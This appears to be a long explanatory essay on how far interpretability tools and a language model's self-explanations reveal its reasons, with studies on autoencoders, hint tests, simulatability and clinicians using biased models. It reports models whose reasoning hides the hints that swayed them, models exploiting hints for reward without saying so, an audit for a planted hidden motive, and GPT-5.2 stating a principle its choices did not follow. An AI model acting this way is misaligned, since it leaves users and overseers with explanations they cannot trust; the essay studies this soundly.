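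Lek and colleagues found that between 76% and 93% of claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models either contradicted the text or had no support in it. Some of those claims may still have described the model correctly, because a true description of something the model inferred would count as unsupported if the text did not mention it. The descriptions did carry information, since another language model given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

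Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller models, unsupported claims became more common. Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than claims about its details. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises people to look for themes and confirm them by other means.

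A description can be mostly false and still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify the activations. A wrong name of the right kind may be enough for the reconstructor, just as a witness who gets a car's model wrong may still help the police find the car.

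An independent experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supports this argument. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another starting from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Their final FVEs were almost the same (0.70 and 0.68), but 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were true, compared with 0.7% of the second's. In a separate run, the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every starting summary, and training removed it completely within 100 rounds. The reconstruction loss evidently removes words that carry no information about the activations, but it can leave false statements in place if they are informative. This may be because the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal.

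Editing a description and observing the effect on the model gives more direct evidence that the description captures something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". The successes are good evidence that the rabbit was part of a plan, since the model had not yet written the second line. The failures may have occurred because the reconstruction was imperfect, or because the plan was spread over other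 layers and tokens.

Better training may reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. But when they applied the same rewards throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. This method can only correct claims that someone can check against the text, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

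### Does the reader know when it is wrong?

Unreliable descriptions would be less of a problem if each came with a trustworthy confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether a related tool, the activation oracle, can provide one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?", whereas an NLA's verbalizer describes activations without being asked a specific question.

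The researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Four oracles received only the activations and had to name the word, which was one of 20. Since the word never appeared in the text, an oracle could not find it by reconstructing what the model had read. Each oracle made 6,000 attempts for each way of measuring confidence. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles.

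| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Share of 20 repeated answers that agree | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of each word on a list of all 20 | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were right. One oracle stated 100% confidence on essentially every attempt, although only 22% of its answers were right. Another was, on average, more confident when it was wrong. Repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agreed worked much better. For one model whose secret word was "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but the agreement between repeated answers was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

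The oracle gave its best results when it was given a list of candidates, which also raised its accuracy. If the surgeon's model had a suitable oracle, she could ask it to choose between the mass, the blood marker and the type of scanner as the main basis for the 0.8. But someone would first have to think to list the scanner, and a hidden shortcut is usually one nobody has thought of. Torrielli and colleagues make a similar point about auditors looking for a hidden objective.

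### What the methods offer each user

Of the four uses of an explanation, these methods have been most successful at finding faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, and before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples. A false detail in a description does little harm here because developers can check each suggestion before acting on it.

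Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The agent had no access to the training data. It identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use an NLA and in under 3% when it could not, so the NLA helped, but the agent still failed in most attempts.

The main difficulty in checking a single answer is that the user cannot choose a case where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues could try many prompts and publish the successes, but the surgeon has only one patient. A reading that reveals nothing suspicious should also do little to reassure her. Suppose the model relies on a shortcut for 20% of patients, and a tool reveals the shortcut in a quarter of those cases and never raises a false alarm. After a clean reading, the chance of a shortcut is still 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that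 if a safety audit using their method found no problem, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

Methods for explaining a model's internal mechanisms have so far done little to help people predict when the model would answer differently. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the written transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

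These explanations also offer little help to a person contesting a decision. An attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes even after pruning, so it could hardly count as the intelligible explanation that European law requires. An NLA's description is easy to read, but a borrower who was refused a loan could not tell which of its claims were true. She would usually learn more from a counterfactual explanation.

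### Access, cost and what a surgeon would need

Anyone with some technical skill can now try these methods on open models, whose parameters are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe free software for making attribution graphs of small models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Anthropic has released its NLA training code, several trained NLAs and an online demonstration. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet normally receives only the output, so the developer would have to produce the explanation.

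Training and using an NLA both take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained NLA then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Attribution graphs require a lot of initial work to train the transcoder, and then an expert's time for each graph. A surgeon waiting for an urgent decision has neither the time nor the training to read one.

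Medical research with these tools is at an early stage. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps only roughly where five language models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. It reports, for instance, that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. A doctor can't use this to find out why the model suggested a particular diagnosis.

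Before a surgeon could rely on such a tool, its builders would have to test it on the kind of model she uses, which reads scans as well as text. They could train several versions of that model with known shortcuts, much as Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow, and count how often the tool finds the shortcut and how often it reports one that is not there. The tests should include unusual patients, since attribution graphs have failed on unusual prompts. The tool would also need a confidence score that distinguishes its right readings from its wrong ones, and a way to report that it has found no satisfactory explanation. A trial would then have to compare surgeons who have the tool with surgeons who have only the 0.8 and the option of rerunning the model on an altered scan. The second group matters because rerunning the model is easy and its result is certain. An internal reading would be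 useful mainly for suggesting an alteration that nobody had thought to try.

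## Explanations the model writes about itself

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. It arrives within seconds, in ordinary sentences, and nobody needs access to the model's activations. A self-explanation is any account a model gives in words of why it answered as it did. Suppose the surgeon's model can also write, and it adds that the mass on the left has irregular edges, which are typical of the disease. She understands this at once, but she still doesn't know whether the edges affected the 0.8.

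### Before the answer and after it

A language model can write its reasons before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a justification. Each token it writes can depend on all the earlier ones, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, while a justification comes too late to do so.

Either kind of explanation can be unfaithful. A justification only has to fit an answer that is already fixed, and a model trained on a lot of medical writing can make a good case for many diagnoses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was this kind of justification.

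A chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, even though it is written before the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on activations which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it. The answer may also depend on something in the prompt that the reasoning leaves out, or the written steps may contain a mistake that has no effect later on. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different perimeter, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside them.

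### The argument that a model cannot explain itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the problem goes deeper than occasional mistakes.

1. An explanation of a model's output, in the sense usual in XAI research, must reflect the process that produced the output. LIME and Shapley values qualify because a program computes them from the model's behaviour.
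2. When a user asks a language model to explain an output, the model simply runs again and predicts a text that satisfies the request.
3. While it writes this text, the model has no access to information about how it produced the output, such as the activations involved.
4. A text cannot reflect information that was unavailable when the model wrote it.
5. So the text is not an explanation of the output. Sarkar calls it an "exoplanation", because it remains outside the process it seems to describe.

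Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in well-known legal databases. That reply came from the same kind of process as the invented cases, so it added no evidence that the cases were real.

Sarkar states the third premise as a condition and does not prove it. Taken literally, the premise is too strong. When a language model writes a token, it can use its activations at earlier tokens, including those in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues later found evidence of this in Gemma 3, where changing the activations just after an answer changed the confidence the model then stated. The model therefore has access to some information about the process that produced its answer, but it is harder to establish whether this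 includes the reasons for the answer.

The fourth premise is also open to doubt, because the same network writes the answer and the explanation. Even with no record of how it reached the answer, the network might mention the considerations that usually influence its answers, and these would often be the ones that influenced this answer.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept Sarkar's argument but think self-explanations can still be useful as arguments that a person can evaluate. Sarkar also thinks they can encourage critical thinking if users don't mistake them for reports on the model. A doctor could check the claim about irregular edges by looking at the edges, as she would if a colleague had suggested it. This may help her judge the diagnosis, but it doesn't tell her what produced the 0.8.

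### Planting a reason

Researchers usually don't know a model's true reasons, so they have nothing to compare its explanation with. A hint test avoids this problem by planting a reason and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Turpin, Michael and colleagues in 2023, reports the best-known early test. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter. When this led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed reasoning to support it and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

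Both models are now several generations old, and neither had the later training that rewards long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models that had this training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their test and repeats it with 12 open models. Young's version works as follows.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
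2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

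The 12 models Young tested switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied a good deal with the kind of hint but little with the size of the model.

| Hint | Share of chains of thought that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
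| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The professor's suggestion is the most worrying case for a doctor. Suppose the surgeon tells the model that she suspects the disease, and it agrees, citing the edges of the mass. If it agreed because of her remark, she will mistake its agreement for independent support. In Young's test, almost half of the chains of thought that followed the professor's suggestion did not acknowledge its influence.

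Measured rates of acknowledgment depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledging one was probably looser, and the model may have changed between the two studies. A second way of judging the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Users therefore can't rely on a single figure for how often a given model leaves out what influenced it, but every model in these tests did so in a substantial share of cases.

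Many users see only the final answer and the short explanation that goes with it. Young searched the models' chains of thought and final answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, users who see only the answer miss the same information.

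### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A network makes a vast number of calculations, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave out nearly all of them. An explanation that omits the hint may still report other things that contributed to the answer.

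Several experiments, mostly on small models, supported this. In one, researchers took chains of thought that the models had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention it, and attached them to the same questions without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable, so the written reasoning had helped to produce the answer.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned the professor hint rose to almost 90% for one small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. For hints that did not involve a person's opinion, the extra attempts made little difference in these small models. They think the increase for the professor hint shows that a model often leaves out the hint because it has limited room.

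They are right to object to the word "unfaithful", and their objection shows that a chain of thought can be worth reading even if it omits something. But someone who has to act on the answer still needs to know if the surgeon's remark pushed the model towards "disease", regardless of whether omitting it makes the explanation unfaithful or just incomplete. She will usually read only one chain of thought, so a mention in the other 15 would not help her.

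### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would call one faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. The hint tests are evidence that a chain of thought can omit relevant causes. The one about the triangle with two different sides is unsound because it contains an error that it never corrects. Most of their evidence is about sufficiency, but Rudin's short list of rules for predicting arrests shows that a chain of thought is not necessary either, since people can inspect the rules completely without any written reasoning.

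They were worried because many researchers assume the opposite. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers about chain of thought up to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them by what they claimed. About a quarter treated the written reasoning as a way to make a model interpretable, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI (38%). They also sorted 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83. With only 42 medical papers, the true share in such research could easily be anywhere from a quarter to a half, but even a quarter would be a lot in a field where doctors may act on the results.

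Barez and colleagues discuss two good replies. One is that a doctor can use a plausible explanation to check a diagnosis against textbook knowledge, even if the model reached it by recalling similar cases. They accept that this has value but think it could encourage too much trust and hide biases. The other is that on hard problems the written steps may be part of the calculation, since models often fail without them. A chain of thought would then be at least partly faithful. They conclude that researchers should test this for each task, for example by changing or deleting a step to see whether the answer changes.

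### Predicting the model from its explanation

Hint tests also work only while models fall for hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures become rarer as models improve, leaving researchers less and less to measure. They propose testing simulatability instead, because a faithful explanation should make the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict.

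Their test has four steps.

1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in only one or two recorded facts.
3. Five other language models, the predictors, see the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case. They predict the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
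4. The model answers the second question, and the researchers count how many predictions were right.

Taking the second case from real records avoids some odd combinations that earlier tests created by altering cases. An altered record of a breast cancer patient, for example, could be medically inconsistent.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

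Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% of the time with them. The gain is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and the largest possible gain was 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The NSG is therefore 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. An NSG of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

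Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. Among small models, explanations tended to be more informative as model size increased, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

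Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated that for Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so variation in its answers accounts for only part of the shortfall.

NSG also differed widely between subjects. Across all the models, it was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. A user who has found a model's explanations informative on one subject has little reason to expect the same on another.

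The predictors were language models, which is one reason for caution. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can ignore an explanation and rely on what they already know about the task. Mayne and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting the predictors' accuracy without explanations. Their result still shows only what five language models can learn from an explanation, and a person might learn more or less.

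### The swapped genders

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one case, researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a self-driving car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women. The same principle still required going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar misleading explanation for the same question.

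GPT-5.2 spared the women both times. Its two answers show that the stated principle did not decide its choices, though they are too few to prove that gender did. A reader who saw only the first answer would have found the principle sensible and had no reason to doubt the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues think most misleading explanations come from models' difficulty in describing how they use the facts that matter to a task, not from hidden bias. In the questions about income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changing their sex, race or age did not. In those about breast cancer, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised their rate by 83%.

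### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

An explanation could help people predict a model's behavior without revealing anything specific to that model. For example, any sensible explanation of why a patient probably has diabetes will mention blood sugar, and most models will use it. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

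| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in three of the rows.)

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. If they are right, Sarkar's third premise is false. But the table also shows that another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was what another competent model would have guessed.

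Similarity between models might account for some or all of the remaining tenth. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection to earlier research of this kind, that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. The objection could apply here because Mayne and colleagues took the replacement explanations only from other model families. If so, a model could explain itself slightly better than a model from another family could, without examining its own workings.

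Other experiments on privileged access have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another in which models were no better at judging their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at judging other models' temperatures.

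*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In the first, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels equally well from the input text alone, so the models might have done the same. In the second, Anthropic researchers added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models, which sometimes reported that something had interfered with them. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this on four open models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported interference in those trials too. They seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not that anyone had changed their activations.

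These results weaken some of the evidence for introspection but don't prove that models lack it. The Claude models might have done better in the second experiment. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate predictions alone can rarely establish whether a model introspects. It proposes checking whether the same internal calculations produce both the decision and the model's report on it.

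Sarkar's conclusion still looks too strong, at least if it means that self-explanations carry no information about how a model decides. The surgeon cares how often that information is right, and may not much care whether it comes from introspection or from similarity. But the accuracy advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points is too small to justify treating a model as an authority on itself.

### What people gain

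Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, with and without its explanation. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the related one whether some birds do.

People predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is an NSG of about 5%, well below the lowest figure for any model in the other study. The gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The two studies are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 is an old model and the questions were different. Still, a user who feels much better informed after reading an explanation may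 have learned very little about the model.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the second question. Participants did badly when the second question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned, and a vivid but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and found that justifications written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought. The weaker of the two predictors gained an average of 31.5 percentage points in accuracy with justifications and 30.2 with chains of thought. Chains of thought are more likely to have caused the answer because they come before it, but in this test they were not more useful for predicting the model.

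### Prediction, rationale and explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) offers a way to sort out what such evidence proves. Although the paper is about researchers who use language models to explain people's choices, it distinguishes predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and truly explaining it, and argues that each needs its own evidence.

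Suppose a language model predicts which gambles people will accept and explains their choices by saying that they dislike losses. The model may predict choices accurately for new gambles, and psychologists may find its explanation sensible, but neither result shows that a dislike of losses caused the choices. People might have been avoiding risk of any kind. To find out, researchers would need gambles for which the two motives lead to different choices. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the model predicts well for some unknown reason and then attaches a familiar psychological explanation.

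The same standard is useful for a model's account of its own answers. The surgeon's model may predict the disease well, and the irregular edges may be a good medical reason to suspect it, but the model could still have relied on the type of scanner. An explanation by another model is the kind of rival Wang has in mind, a plausible story from a source that played no part in the decision. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations were better than another model's explanations, but not by much.

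### One explanation and no way to sort it

An average gain means that a user who reads many explanations from the same model will predict its answers better with them than without, provided she can use them as well as the predictors did.

NSG is a much weaker guide to the one explanation in front of her. Suppose again that explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80%. Over 1,000 cases, they might correct 100 wrong predictions and make no right ones wrong, or they might correct 170 and make 70 right ones wrong. The NSG is 33% either way, but in the second situation 70 readers would have been better off without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

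If about 7% of a model's explanations are highly misleading, the surgeon might decide that a risk of one in 14 is acceptable. But that figure is an average over a particular set of questions, and the rate may be much higher for cases like her patient's. Like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, she can't reduce the risk by reading more carefully. The model's stated confidence may help a little. In early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were more informative when the model was more confident, but they did not show that confidence could be used to identify the misleading ones.

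Even an explanation that perfectly predicts what the model will do would not show that the model's answer is right. A true report that the 0.8 came from the type of scanner would be a reason to distrust that number. If the explanation mentions only the irregular edges, the surgeon has a reason to examine them and a hypothesis that the model relied on them. She can't confirm that hypothesis from the text, just as nobody could have discovered what was wrong with GPT-5.2's principle without asking the question again with the genders swapped.

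## How people act on confidence scores and explanations

A surgeon who reads a model's explanation that a mass has irregular edges might look at the scan again, or she might feel surer of the model's score of 0.8 and operate. Researchers test which is more likely by giving people a task, a model's answers and some extra information, then counting how often the people's final answers are right.

### Confidence scores

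In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction, saw some information from a model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and was stated as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

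Participants who saw no confidence scores chose the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the model before seeing its prediction. The scores therefore helped people match their trust to the model's reliability from case to case.

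However, their final predictions were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was very high, participants had usually made the same prediction already, so they had little to gain by following it. When its confidence was low, they were less accurate than the model, so overriding it didn't help either. Abstention has the same limitation if the people who take over the uncertain cases are less accurate on them than the model.

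Confidence scores should be more useful to someone who has information the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by training one version of the model without marital status and telling participants about the omission. This change made no clear difference, perhaps because it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases by only one percentage point.

In a second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. They chose the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence, as people with no extra information had done. The chart might have warned them about doubtful predictions, because the bars for and against a high income nearly balance when the model's confidence is low. Only nine people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

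### Learning to correct a misleading score

People may be able to learn from experience that a model's confidence is too high. In a March 2026 experiment reported in *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants did this 50 times, each time judging whether the AI was right and immediately learning whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence.

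| The AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low, but found it much harder to correct for reversed confidence. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in the reversed-confidence group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

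Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI states, and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each trial, g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then b changes by a fraction of the error g − v, and w changes by a fraction of that error times log(c / (1 − c)). With the average values for the group that saw an overconfident AI, a stated confidence of 60% gives a v of about 70% at first and about 32% after 50 trials.

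People needed 50 results to learn this, each given immediately, and the scores were unusually informative. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, which implies an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the smaller model in *CALIBER*. Less informative scores would probably take longer to learn from.

A surgeon may never get this kind of feedback. If she uses the model for one patient a month, she will need more than four years to see 50 outcomes, and the hospital may replace the model in the meantime. She soon finds out whether a patient had the disease if she operates, but if she waits, she may not find out for months, or at all if the patient goes to another hospital. Since she operates mostly on patients with high scores, she learns mostly about them. Treatment can also hide a model's mistakes, as intensive care did for asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

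Li and Steyvers suggest that designers could tolerate worse calibration if people can learn to correct for it, though they acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make this learning harder. Their suggestion may be reasonable for a tool that someone uses many times a day and whose predictions can soon be checked. For a model that a surgeon uses, the hospital should correct the scores itself, because it can combine the outcomes of all its surgeons' patients.

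### Explanations and agreement

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the model alone was more accurate than people using it in the studies they compared. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to follow such a model more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them judge which answers are right.

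Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

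On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the phrases that most influenced the answer reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected the explanations.

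For the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. As an invented example, suppose an explanation leads people to accept two more of every 100 right answers and ten more of every 100 wrong ones. If the model is right 84% of the time, people gain 1.7 correct decisions per 100 cases and lose 1.6. If it is right 95% of the time, they gain 1.9 and lose 0.5. The explanation would then look useful on average, even though people would still be more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

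The book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. People could easily recognise most of these mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the model less.

They also tried giving evidence for both possible answers when the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not improve. Doubting the model helped only if people could find the right answer themselves, which was also the difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

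### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians know much more about their task than online workers usually do, so they might make better use of an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

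Each clinician saw a model's prediction for each of six cases. Three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website. One biased model gave everyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. One group of 226 clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model, and another group of 231 did not (group sizes from The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors). Without any AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

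| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

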